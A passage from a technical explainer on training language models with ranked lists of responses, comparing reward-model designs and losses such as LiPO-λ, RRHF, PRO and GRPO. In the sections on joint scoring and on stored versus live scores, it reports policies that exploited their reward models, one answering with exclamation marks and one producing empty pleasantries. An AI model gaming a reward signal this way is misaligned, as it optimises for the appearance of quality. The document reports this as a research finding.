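The coefficient should be compared with a random baseline, because random answers also produce many consistent triads. A judge who tosses a coin for each pair makes about a quarter of the triads circular. In a list of eight responses, that is 14 of the 56 triads. At most 20 can be circular, so the coefficient is 0.3. In a list of four, random choices give an average coefficient of 0.5. A high coefficient also doesn't prove that the judge is accurate, since a judge who always prefers the longer response never produces a circular triad.

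Zhang and colleagues designed a reward model that can represent cycles with only K passes. For each response it outputs a vector (a list of numbers) instead of one score. In the smallest version the vector has two entries, $u$ and $v$, and the probability that response $i$ beats response $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(u_i v_j - v_i u_j)$$

If $v$ is 1 for every response, this is the Bradley-Terry model with $u$ as the score. But if the vectors for three responses have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, the first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 70%. On a test set of cyclic preferences that Zhang and colleagues built themselves, the model was right almost every time, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing.

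This flexibility can make the estimates less accurate. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) gives a toy example in which each of K responses has a true score and people label each pair n times. A scalar estimate of a response's score uses the labels from all K−1 pairs that include it, while a separate estimate for each pair uses only that pair's n labels. The upper bound on the error is larger for separate estimates by a factor of order √K. The example favors scalar models by assuming that true scores exist. It also overstates the problem for real pairwise models, which apply what they learn from one pair to others. The accuracy lost in practice depends on how common real cycles are, and a list with a real cycle has no natural order to recover.

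### LiPO's matrix of win probabilities

Training on a ranked list requires an order or a score per response, so a developer with a pairwise model still has to combine its comparisons. Liu and colleagues put them in a K-by-K matrix Ψ, where the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the estimated probability that response $i$ beats response $j$. They then average each row:

$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \Psi_{ij}$$

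The label $\psi_i$ is the chance that response $i$ beats a response drawn at random from the list, where meeting itself counts as half a win. Suppose that four responses have scores of 2.0, 1.2, 1.0 and −0.5, and that the win probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The matrix is then:

| | Against the first | Against the second | Against the third | Against the fourth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
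| First (2.0) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Second (1.2) | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Third (1.0) | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Fourth (−0.5) | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The averages keep the order and show that the second and third responses are close. A pairwise model fills in the entries directly, and those entries may not be consistent with any set of scores.

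Averaging also produces an order when the comparisons form a cycle, but that order may not be the one that contradicts the fewest comparisons. Suppose A beats B with probability 90%, B beats C with 70%, and C beats A with 60%. The labels are 0.60 for A, 0.47 for C and 0.43 for B. The resulting order, A, C, B, contradicts two of the three comparisons, whereas A, B, C would contradict only one. This happens because averaging gives a lopsided win more weight than a narrow one, which is reasonable if the probabilities are accurate.

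The labels in a list always average 0.5, provided that the two probabilities for each pair add up to 1. A list of four excellent responses therefore has the same average label as a list of four terrible ones. A response's label also falls if a stronger response is added to the list.

Liu and colleagues say their method is limited by the number of comparisons, which grows quadratically with the number of responses. Going from 8 to 16 responses raises the number of pairs from 28 to 120. They note that a fixed dataset needs these comparisons only once, before training starts, and suggest that future versions could reconstruct the labels from only some of the comparisons.

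### Scoring the whole list in one pass

A reward model can also process all the responses together. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built such a model for prompts that include images or videos. The input is the prompt followed by all the responses, with a special separator token between responses. The model processes this sequence once, and a small additional network turns the internal state at the last token of each response into a score for that response.

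The training loss is the cross-entropy between these scores and the response that people ranked first:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{r_i}}$$

This is the first factor of the Plackett-Luce product, and for two responses it is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The order of the remaining responses does not affect it. Yang and colleagues also tried the full Plackett-Luce loss, which averaged 63.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 64.8% for the shorter loss. They conclude that learning to identify the best response is more effective, but one benchmark accounts for the whole difference. The full loss averaged a tenth of a point higher on the other five, so it is still unclear which loss is better for a developer who needs the whole order.

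The finished model orders whole lists fairly well. On video questions with four responses each, it put 77.4% of pairs in the same order as people did. Two other scalar models scored 74.4% and 74.0%. Qwen3-VL-32B, a general model eight times the finished model's size, scored 77.8% when used as a judge, but it needed six comparisons per list.

The speed gain depends on how long the prompt is compared with the responses. For K responses of R tokens each and a prompt of P tokens, scoring the responses separately means processing K(P+R) tokens, while scoring them together means processing P+KR. For example, a 12,000-token video prompt with four 100-token responses requires processing 48,400 tokens separately but 12,400 together, or 3.9 times fewer. Yang and colleagues measured similar gains on video, with up to 3.9 times lower latency (waiting time) and 4.0 times fewer FLOPs (arithmetic operations)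 for four responses. For images, which have shorter prompts, the gains were about 2.0 and 2.3 times.

Text prompts are often much shorter than the responses, in which case processing the responses together saves little. With a 50-token question and eight 500-token answers, the model processes 4,400 tokens if it scores the answers separately and 4,050 if it scores them together, a saving of about 8%. For long prompts, a scalar model could avoid much of the repeated work by processing the prompt once and reusing the result for each response.

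Yang and colleagues tested accuracy by training both designs on the same 73,000 examples, starting from two different base models:

| Base model | Scoring | Average of six benchmarks | Best of four, images | Best of four, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | Together | 64.8% | 52.5% | 47.1% |
| Molmo2-4B | Separately | 54.0% | 41.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Together | 65.1% | 58.8% | 47.5% |
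| Qwen3-VL-4B | Separately | 63.0% | 49.6% | 40.6% |

Scoring the responses together was clearly better at finding the best of four with both base models. The large gap in the Molmo2 averages is less convincing, because the version that scored responses separately did worse than Molmo2-4B did as an LLM judge without any reward training (59.7% on average), which suggests that something went wrong in that version's training. With Qwen3-VL, scoring separately was better on three of the four benchmarks that contain only pairs. The two designs also used different losses, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from processing the responses together.

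Joint scoring may rank the same responses differently when their order changes, a problem that scalar models avoid. Each token in these networks can draw only on the tokens before it (causal attention), so the model scores the first of four responses without comparing it to the others, while the fourth's score can depend on the other three. Yang and colleagues shuffle the responses during training so that the model does not learn to favor a position, but this doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking. A developer could average the scores from several orders, but putting each response in each position once takes K passes for K responses, as many as a scalar model needs.

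The researchers also used both kinds of reward model to train a policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt, using four responses per prompt. On WildVision, a test of open-ended answers about images with GPT-4 as judge, the policy's win rate rose from 54.6% to 60.2% with joint scoring and to 55.8% with separate scoring. Of the four policies trained with separate scores, two exploited the reward model, and one of these eventually answered every input with exclamation marks.

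Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the comparative scores, but the training settings also differed. Three of the four policies trained on separate scores, including both failures, were penalized less than half as strongly as the joint run for moving away from the reference model. The fourth had a much stronger penalty and a lower learning rate, and it did not improve on the starting policy. A run with identical settings would be a fairer test.

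### Asking an LLM judge about the whole list

An LLM judge can also evaluate a whole list of responses in one prompt. Yang and colleagues compared this with asking the judge about each of the six pairs in a list of four responses and counting wins. On image questions, GPT-5 picked the best response about equally often either way (87.5% with one prompt and 87.1% with six comparisons). Qwen3-VL-32B did better with one prompt (67.5% against 60.8%), but R1-Reward, a model trained to reason about which response is better, did worse (40.0% against 58.8%). Whether one call can replace six therefore depends on the judge, and a developer can check this on a small set of human-ranked lists.

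Judging responses together may also make repeated runs more consistent. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a judge evaluated the same responses several times, and the variance of the resulting rewards was 0.016 when it ranked the responses together and 0.026 when it scored them one by one. Lower variance doesn't mean the rankings are more accurate, because a judge that always ranked the first response highest would have no variance.

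*From Absolute to Relative* (2026) trains a model to take a list of responses and output their order directly. The rankings used to train it put responses with verified correct answers above incorrect ones and mostly use a scalar model's scores to order responses within each group. Where those scores contradict the verified answers, a stronger language model supplies the ranking. The output contains no scores, so it doesn't show developers which adjacent responses are nearly equal.

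### What the order leaves out

The four scores from the matrix example, 2.0, 1.2, 1.0 and −0.5, show how much that indication can matter. The first response beats the second with probability 0.69, and the second beats the third with probability 0.55, barely better than a coin toss. The Plackett-Luce probability of the whole order is

$$\frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0}+e^{1.2}+e^{1.0}+e^{-0.5}} \times \frac{e^{1.2}}{e^{1.2}+e^{1.0}+e^{-0.5}} \times \frac{e^{1.0}}{e^{1.0}+e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.527 \times 0.500 \times 0.818 \approx 0.215$$

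The reward model's scores imply a chance of nearly four in five that a human judge would rank the responses in an order other than the one sorted by score. The order with the second and third responses swapped is almost as likely as the sorted order, with probability 0.182. Last place is more certain than first place, since the fourth response comes last with probability 0.75 and the first response comes first with probability 0.53.

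Scores of 8, 4, 0 and −4 would rank the four responses in that order with a probability of 0.95. Sorting discards the gaps between scores, so a training method that uses only the order treats these scores the same as closer ones in the same order. Liu and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier methods, which would treat labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49.

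The accuracy of these probabilities depends on the reward model's calibration. If it is well calibrated, people choose the higher-scoring response about 69% of the time when the scores differ by 0.8. A developer can check this on held-out human comparisons. The probabilities describe how much judges would disagree if the scores were right, but they don't account for the chance that the scores are wrong, as they may be for an unfamiliar kind of response.

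The formula also requires scores on the Bradley-Terry scale. ArmoRM's scores and LiPO's labels instead lie between 0 and 1. Applying the sigmoid to the difference between the labels 0.71 and 0.23 would give the first response a 62% chance of beating the fourth, compared with 92% in the matrix.

A scalar model rarely gives two different responses exactly the same score unless the developer rounds the scores. Rating responses from 1 to 5 with an LLM judge produces many ties, as does counting wins. In the all-pairs method that *RankBuffer* describes, responses with equal win rates share the higher rank, as in 1, 1, 3. The method then converts ranks into evenly spaced rewards between 1 and −1. Our four responses would receive 1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1, with equal gaps between them even though the second and third scores differ by 0.2 and the third and fourth by 1.5.

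A developer can create ties deliberately by setting a minimum score margin. With a margin of 0.5, the second and third responses tie and the ranks become 1, 2, 2, 4. Dropping tied pairs from the training data removes the comparisons that are most likely to be wrong. But a margin can produce inconsistent ties. With a margin of 0.9, the first response ties with the second and the second with the third, yet the first beats the third.

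*TrustJudge* (2025) counts both this pattern and cycles as inconsistencies when an LLM judge produces them. The example shows that perfectly consistent scores can also produce this pattern, so a developer should count it separately from cycles. But margins do not explain all the inconsistency in LLM judges. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses thresholds to decide which comparisons count as wins, and reports similar patterns of inconsistency without the thresholds.

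Margins are safe to use across prompts because they depend only on differences within a list. Raw scores have no common zero point across prompts, as the first section showed, so a rule such as "keep every response that scores above 1.0" could keep all the answers to one question and none of the answers to another, even if they are equally good. Scores from different versions of a reward model also lack a common zero point, so stored scores need a record of which version produced them.

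GRPO adjusts for differences between prompts by subtracting the list's average score from each score and dividing by the standard deviation. For our four responses this gives 1.19, 0.30, 0.08 and −1.58. *GRRM* (2026) points out that training then reinforces a response only if it scores above its list's average, so a reward model that ranks two responses in the wrong order can push the policy in the wrong direction. The division also removes the scale of the gaps between scores. Scores of 0.020, 0.012, 0.010 and −0.005 would give the same four values, even though Bradley-Terry puts the probability of either response winning close to 50% in every comparison among them.

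## How a policy is trained on the ranked responses

Once a reward model has scored a list of responses, a loss turns the scores into changes to the policy. Some losses use only the best response, some use only the order, and others also use the gaps between scores. This section compares them on the four responses from the previous section, which the reward model scored 2.0, 1.2, 1.0 and −0.5. The policy's own score for response $i$, $s_i$, is the DPO score from the first section. It is positive if the policy is more likely than the reference model to write that response, and negative if it is less likely.

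The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so every $s_i$ starts at zero. Training then raises some scores and lowers others. The gradient of the loss determines the direction and size of each change, which we call the push on that response.

### What each loss takes from the same list

The simplest method fine-tunes the policy on the winner:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)$$

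The gradient makes every token of the top-ranked response more likely. The other three responses helped to pick it, but the update gives the policy no information about what was wrong with them.

A DPO pair made from the best and worst responses also uses the bottom of the list:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ends}} = -\log \sigma(s_1 - s_4)$$

Training pushes the first response's score up and the fourth's down with equal strength, $1-\sigma(s_1-s_4)$. This strength starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.12 once the policy scores the first response 2 points above the fourth. The second and third responses have no effect.

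Training on all six pairs brings them in:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}} = -\sum_{i \text{ above } j} \log \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

Each response gets one push up for every response ranked below it and one push down for every response ranked above it. The second of four responses, for example, gets two pushes up and one down.

The full-order loss is the negative logarithm of the Plackett-Luce probability from the first section, with the policy's scores in place of the reward model's:

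$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{order}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

At each choice, the gradient raises the probability of the response that should come next and lowers the probability of the others still in the list, lowering each in proportion to how likely the policy is to pick it. The gradient lowers the fourth-ranked response at all three choices, so it lowers that response the most.

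Neither the all-pairs loss nor the full-order loss uses the gaps between the reward model's scores. LiPO-λ, the method that Liu and colleagues recommend, gives each pair its own weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda} = -\sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij} \log \sigma(s_i - s_j), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \left|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\right| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

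Here $\psi_i$ is the label from LiPO's matrix of win probabilities (0.71, 0.55, 0.51 and 0.23 for our list), and $\tau_i$ is the position of response $i$ in the list sorted by the policy's scores. The first factor is large when the labels are far apart, and the second is large when one of the two responses is near the top. Their product is the amount by which discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure of ranking quality in search engines, would change if the two responses swapped places.

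If the policy ranks the responses in the same order as the reward model, the pair of first and fourth responses gets about 50 times the weight of the pair of second and third. The weights also change during training. If the policy moved the second and third responses into its top two places, the weight of that pair would nearly triple.

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *AMPO*, divide the responses into a good set and a bad set:

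$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sets}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{good}} e^{z_i}}{\sum_{i \in \text{good} \,\cup\, \text{bad}} e^{z_i}}, \qquad z_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) + \alpha\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

In this formula, $r_i$ is the reward model's score, $\bar r$ is the average score of the chosen responses, and α sets how much the scores matter. The gradient shifts share of the total from the bad set to the good set. The loss has no target order within either set. Oddly, if two bad responses are equally probable, the gradient pushes down harder on the one with the higher reward-model score.

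GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the previous section, centers and scales the scores within the list:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_K)}$$

The push on each response is proportional to its advantage, $A_i$. The table compares these methods at the start of training, with each push given as a multiple of the push on the first response. The LiPO-λ row assumes that the policy's first tiny changes put the list in the reward model's order. The row for sets assumes one good response and three bad ones, α = 0, and equal probabilities.

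| Loss | First (2.0) | Second (1.2) | Third (1.0) | Fourth (−0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the best | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best against worst | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| All pairs | 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −1 |
| Full order | 1 | 0.56 | −0.11 | −1.44 |
| LiPO-λ | 1 | 0.00 | −0.22 | −0.78 |
| One good, three bad | 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| GRPO | 1 | 0.26 | 0.07 | −1.33 |

The methods differ most in how they treat the second response. The full-order loss makes it much more likely, LiPO-λ leaves its probability unchanged, and the loss for sets makes it less likely. The ranking is not enough to determine which is right, because the second-ranked of four responses may be excellent or poor.

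### RRHF

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) designed *RRHF* as a simpler alternative to PPO. It trains the policy on ranked lists with a loss that is zero for pairs already in the right order. PPO usually keeps four networks in memory (the policy, the reward model, the reference model and a value model that predicts how much reward to expect), while RRHF needs only one or two.

The policy's score for a response is its average log-probability per token:

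$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens. Without the division, long responses would nearly always score lower, because each extra token makes the sum more negative. The ranking loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j)$$

A pair adds to this loss only if the policy gives the worse response the higher average. The gradient then lowers the worse response's average and raises the better one's, with constant strength, until the two are equal. This is called a hinge loss. Some versions continue until the better response's average is higher by a set margin, but Yuan and colleagues got good results without a margin and did not want another setting to tune.

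Suppose the policy's averages for our four responses are −1.4, −1.1, −1.6 and −1.2. Three pairs are in the wrong order: the second response is 0.3 above the first, and the fourth is 0.2 above the first and 0.4 above the third. These gaps add up to a loss of 0.9. The three pairs push the first response up twice and the third up once, and they push the second down once and the fourth down twice. The second-best response therefore becomes less likely, but only until the first has a higher average.

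The total loss adds ordinary fine-tuning on the response with the highest reward-model score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRHF}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} - \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{best},t} \mid x, y_{\text{best},<t})$$

The ranking term depends only on how likely the responses are relative to each other, so the policy could satisfy it by making bad responses less likely without making any good response more likely. The fine-tuning term works against this. In the experiments, removing the ranking term lowered the trained policy's average reward from −1.03 to −1.14, close to the starting policy's −1.18. Multiplying the ranking term's weight by 10 or 100 also made the results worse.

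Yuan and colleagues write that the scorer "can be a human or a neural network". Either works because the loss uses only the order of the scores. In their main experiment, they used a reward model that matched human choices on 68.5% of test pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. To train a separate policy called Wombat, they used ChatGPT as an LLM judge.

The main experiment started from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. Each ranked list had six responses, four from the starting policy and two from the dataset. The policy trained with RRHF had an average reward of −1.03, the same as with PPO, and reached −0.96 when the four responses were sampled differently. Human raters preferred the RRHF policy in 27% of cases and the PPO policy in 25%, and called the rest ties. RRHF therefore matched PPO with a simpler training setup, but these results don't show that it produced better answers.

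Yuan and colleagues also compared the trained policy's reward with that of the best response in each list it was trained on. The best responses averaged −0.95, and the trained policy scored −1.02 across the runs compared. With LLaMA as the starting policy, the figures were −1.27 and −1.34. The researchers conclude that RRHF teaches the policy to produce in one attempt a response roughly as good as the best of several attempts before training. If so, a policy trained on a fixed set of lists can become only about as good as the best responses in them.

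### PRO and the full order

*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents PRO, which uses the full-order loss. It scores responses by the policy's average log-probability, as RRHF does, so it has no reference model. PRO also adds fine-tuning on the best response, weighted by $0.05(K-1)^2$, which is 0.05 for pairs and 0.8 for lists of five.

Song and colleagues noticed that this loss treats a slightly worse response like a much worse one. They therefore multiply each policy score by the gap between reward-model scores before computing each choice. For the first choice in our list, the multipliers for the second, third and fourth responses are 0.8, 1.0 and 2.5, and the first response gets the largest of these, 2.5. This is meant to penalize responses more heavily when their reward-model scores are far lower.

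The formula does not always achieve this. Average log-probabilities are negative, so a large multiplier also shrinks a response's term in the denominator. If all four responses average −0.5 per token, the first choice pushes the fourth response down about a third harder than the second. If they all average −1.2, it pushes the fourth only about 40% as hard as the second. Song and colleagues still report that the multipliers helped considerably without the fine-tuning term and somewhat with it.

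They tested PRO by training LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data. One version used the original human-labeled pairs. Two others added a response from Alpaca or ChatGPT to each pair and ranked the three responses with a reward model. A different reward model then scored the trained policies from 0 to 100:

| Training lists | Fine-tuning on the best | RRHF | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 48.8 | 52.3 | 52.8 | 55.4 |
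| Pairs plus an Alpaca response | 57.7 | 55.4 | 59.3 | 58.7 |
| Pairs plus a ChatGPT response | 63.8 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 68.0 |

PRO's lead over DPO on the human pairs must come from something other than using the full order, such as the fine-tuning term or the lack of a reference model, because a list of two contains only one pair. With the Alpaca lists, DPO was slightly ahead. The source of the third response mattered more than the choice of loss, since replacing Alpaca's response with ChatGPT's raised PRO's score by more than 9 points. Fine-tuning on the best response also did well on the longer lists, and Song and colleagues describe it as a competitive baseline.

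### Comparing losses on the same lists

The 2024 LiPO experiments give a clearer answer because Liu and colleagues trained on identical lists and changed only the loss. The policies were T5 models with 770 million parameters, small and old by current standards. The tasks were Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. An 11-billion-parameter pairwise reward model compared every pair of the eight responses to each prompt.

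The table shows how often each policy's output beat the reference text, as judged separately by the reward model that had labeled the lists and by PaLM 2, a general language model.

| Loss | Summaries, reward model | Summaries, LLM judge | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on each label | 49.4% | 39.9% | 57.6% | 22.0% |
| Softmax over the list | 75.4% | 58.6% | 73.2% | 28.9% |
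| Hinge loss on all pairs | 87.2% | 67.2% | 89.7% | 42.1% |
| DPO on all pairs | 88.5% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
| Full order (Plackett-Luce) | 88.3% | 67.1% | 90.6% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 47.9% |

The squared-error loss, $\sum_i (\psi_i - s_i)^2$, fits each policy score to its label separately. Every label is positive and every $s_i$ starts at zero, so this loss initially makes even the worst response in the list more likely. That probably explains much of its poor result. The softmax loss gives each response a target share of the list in proportion to its label. For our four responses, it stops separating the first from the fourth once their policy scores are 1.1 apart. Liu and colleagues add that this loss suits data with few positive labels, such as clicks on search results, whereas the responses sampled from a policy all tend to be plausible.

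The full-order loss matched DPO trained on all pairs for summaries and did slightly worse for dialogue. Both policies were trained on the same eight-response rankings, so a longer ranking helps only if the loss makes good use of it. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the full-order loss enforcing one exact order regardless of the label values. In our list, it keeps pushing the policy to rank the second response above the third, although the reward model gives that order only a 55% chance of being right. DPO on all pairs has the same fault, but they suggest that it does less harm when the pairs are separate.

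LiPO-λ had the highest win rate in every column. With the LLM judge, it led all-pairs DPO by about 3 points on dialogue but only 1 point on summaries, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Win rates computed with the reward model are weaker evidence because that model also produced the training labels. When Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 11-billion-parameter policies, LiPO-λ led all-pairs DPO by 1.4 points on summaries and 1.0 on dialogue, again with the LLM judge.

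Human raters also picked the best of three responses, with three raters per comparison. On summaries, they chose LiPO-λ 40% of the time, all-pairs DPO 19% and the full-order loss 16%. On dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. The remaining cases were ties. The same raters scored quality from 1 to 5, and the differences were small: 3.80, 3.63 and 3.67 on summaries, and 3.72, 3.66 and 3.66 on dialogue.

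Another experiment varied the number of responses per list on the summary task. Most losses did better with lists longer than two, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists grew. The weights $\Delta_{ij}$ appear to be responsible for this improvement, since replacing either of their factors with a constant gave worse results on both tasks. Replacing both factors turns LiPO-λ into DPO on all pairs.

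The last test used human rankings from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, with three ranked responses per prompt. The rankings came without scores, so Liu and colleagues counted each higher rank as a certain win, which gives every list the labels 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons with the reference text, all-pairs DPO 25.5% and the full-order loss 23.5%. This order fits the other results, but the test had only 155 prompts, and LiPO-λ's lead over DPO amounts to two or three prompts.

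### List-based losses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since reused LiPO-λ's weights and proposed several alternatives. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) applies the weighted loss to rankings across languages, which penalizes moving a good response down the list more than swapping responses near the bottom.

AMPO tests whether a policy learns more from several bad responses than from one. Gupta and colleagues sampled 32 responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored them with a Skywork reward model, and trained on the best response against a small group of bad ones. The baseline was SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model, trained on the best and worst responses. On AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judges responses to 805 instructions, the baseline's length-corrected win rate was 47.6%. Using the lowest-scoring responses as the bad group gave 50.8%, and choosing bad responses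 that differed from one another gave 52.4%. The starting model's win rate was 28.4%, so training on a single pair already gave most of the gain. The two methods also use different losses, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra bad responses contributed.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* keeps the Plackett-Luce loss but makes it less sensitive to wrong rankings by combining two terms, one for the recorded ranking and one for the worst-case ranking. The worst case is the ranking to which the policy assigns the lowest probability. Under Plackett-Luce, this is the policy's own order reversed, so it can be found with a sort. Reducing the loss for the reversed order pulls the policy's scores closer together, which keeps the policy from becoming too confident in an order that may be wrong.

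The f-RPO method in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* departs further from Plackett-Luce. It regards training as separating two distributions, one weighted toward high-ranked responses and the other toward low-ranked ones. Different measures of the distance between distributions give different losses. The version based on total variation is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TV}} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} \rho_i \left[ -\sigma(s_i) + \sum_{j=i+1}^{K} q_{j \mid i}\, \sigma(s_j) \right]$$

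The weight $\rho_i$ is proportional to $K-i$, so high ranks count more. The weight $q_{j \mid i}$ is proportional to $j-i$, so responses far below rank $i$ count more than those just below it. At the start of training, the relative pushes on our four responses are 1, 0.50, −0.22 and −1.28, close to those from the full-order loss. The two losses differ later because the push on a response here is proportional to $\sigma(s_i)(1-\sigma(s_i))$, which is 0.25 when $s_i$ is zero but only 0.02 when it is 4 or −4. Once training has moved $s_i$ far from zero, the response gets little further push.

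The f-RPO experiments used five responses per prompt from models of varying ability, ranked by Skywork-Reward-V2. The researchers kept only lists in which neighboring responses had clearly different scores, which avoids the problem of near-ties at the cost of some data. GPT-4.1 mini then compared the trained policies with their starting models:

| Loss | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
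|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full order (Plackett-Luce) | 56.5% | 51.3% | 68.9% | 48.6% |
| Ranking loss based on the Mallows family | 58.8% | 61.7% | 83.2% | 50.8% |
| f-RPO, total variation | 81.2% | 65.8% | 94.8% | 55.3% |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 70.1% | 69.1% | 88.3% | 51.2% |

A win rate of 50% means no improvement, so the full-order loss barely improved two of the four models. The large differences between losses on the same rankings support LiPO's main finding. However, the comparison omits all-pairs DPO and LiPO-λ, so it's still unclear whether f-RPO produces better answers than either of them.

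In a separate f-RPO experiment, the full-order loss did slightly better than pairwise DPO. The experiment measured how well the policy's probabilities reproduced the reward model's order, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Across three models, the full-order loss scored 0.113, 0.047 and 0.453, compared with 0.100, 0.042 and 0.448 for DPO. Both had the same number of training steps, but DPO may have worked through fewer rankings because a ranking of five responses expands into ten pairs. Also, a policy that orders given responses better won't necessarily write better ones, and LiPO measured the quality of the responses the policy wrote.

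### Group-relative reinforcement learning

GRPO uses the reward model's scores directly and has no loss over pairs or orders. It is still closely related to the pairwise methods, because a score's distance from the list average is the average of its distances from every score in the list:

$$r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_K) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} (r_i - r_j)$$

In all-pairs DPO, each pair initially contributes a push of the same size. In GRPO, each pair contributes in proportion to its score gap.

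The method comes from DeepSeekMath, a 2024 project of the Chinese company DeepSeek. PPO needs a value model to judge whether a response did better than expected. As *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, explains, GRPO drops that model and uses the list's average score as the standard of comparison instead. The policy then maximizes

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t} \min\!\Big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\Big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

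where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. If a response scored above average, the gradient makes each of its tokens more likely. The clipping stops the push once a token has become too much more likely, for example by 20% if ε = 0.2. For a response below the average, the signs are reversed.

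The advantage depends on the other samples, so a small group gives a noisy estimate. Lambert says this is why developers often use many more samples per prompt with GRPO than with PPO. *OR Else* (2026) adds that the result depends on how varied the scores are, and even on how the standard deviation is computed. Dividing by K−1 instead of K would reduce the top advantage in our list from 1.19 to 1.03. With 64 samples, the difference would be less than 1%.

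Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to prompts where the scores vary little. Suppose a checker gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65, but if four are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1. The extra weight may be useful when rare successes are informative, but with a reward model it can also amplify the noise in nearly equal scores.

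Dividing by $|y_i|$ also weakens the penalty per token on longer bad responses. A bad response of 500 tokens gets a fifth of the penalty per token that a bad response of 100 tokens gets, so training can favor longer bad answers. Dr. GRPO, a later version, corrects this bias toward length. *OR Else* keeps the group-relative advantages but replaces the clipped objective, so developers can choose the two parts separately.

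### Stored rankings and live scores

LiPO and the main RRHF runs use stored rankings. The developer samples and scores every list before training starts, and doesn't need the reward model after that. PPO and GRPO use live scores. The policy generates new responses throughout training and the reward model scores each one, so the scores reflect the policy's current behavior. Stored rankings may eventually describe responses that the policy no longer generates.

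Yuan and colleagues tried both with the RRHF loss, starting from Alpaca. They used a separate language model, GPT-2, to measure perplexity, where higher values mean less natural text.

| How the lists were made | Average reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled once from the starting policy | −1.02 | 14.8 |
| Sampled again for a second round of training | −0.96 | 14.3 |
| Sampled again for a third round | −0.94 | 14.5 |
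| Live, with the sampling policy updated every 32 steps | 0.34 | 63.8 |
| Live, with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy | −0.86 | 19.8 |

The live version's reward of 0.34 was far above any other method's in the study, and above the −1.24 average for the responses that people preferred in the dataset. But its answers were friendly and empty. It thanked the user, said it was glad to help and offered more help. The policy had learned to produce text that the reward model overrated, and continued sampling let it move further in that direction.

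Stored rankings make this harder, because the policy learns only from responses that it or another source wrote before training. A strange response can rank high only if someone sampled it. The same limit keeps the policy's reward close to that of the best responses in the lists. Live scoring removes this limit for both good and bad responses, so it needs another restraint. In the RRHF experiment, the penalty gave the highest reward among the versions that still wrote sensible text. But it required a reference model and another setting to tune, which Yuan and colleagues had wanted to avoid. Live training also took about 30 hours instead of 4 to 6.

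Sampling again between rounds is a compromise that updates the lists without running the reward model during training. It gave RRHF steady but shrinking gains. AMPO's design also calls for new samples after each update, but in its reported experiments, the training lists came from the starting model, so the results are evidence for stored rankings.

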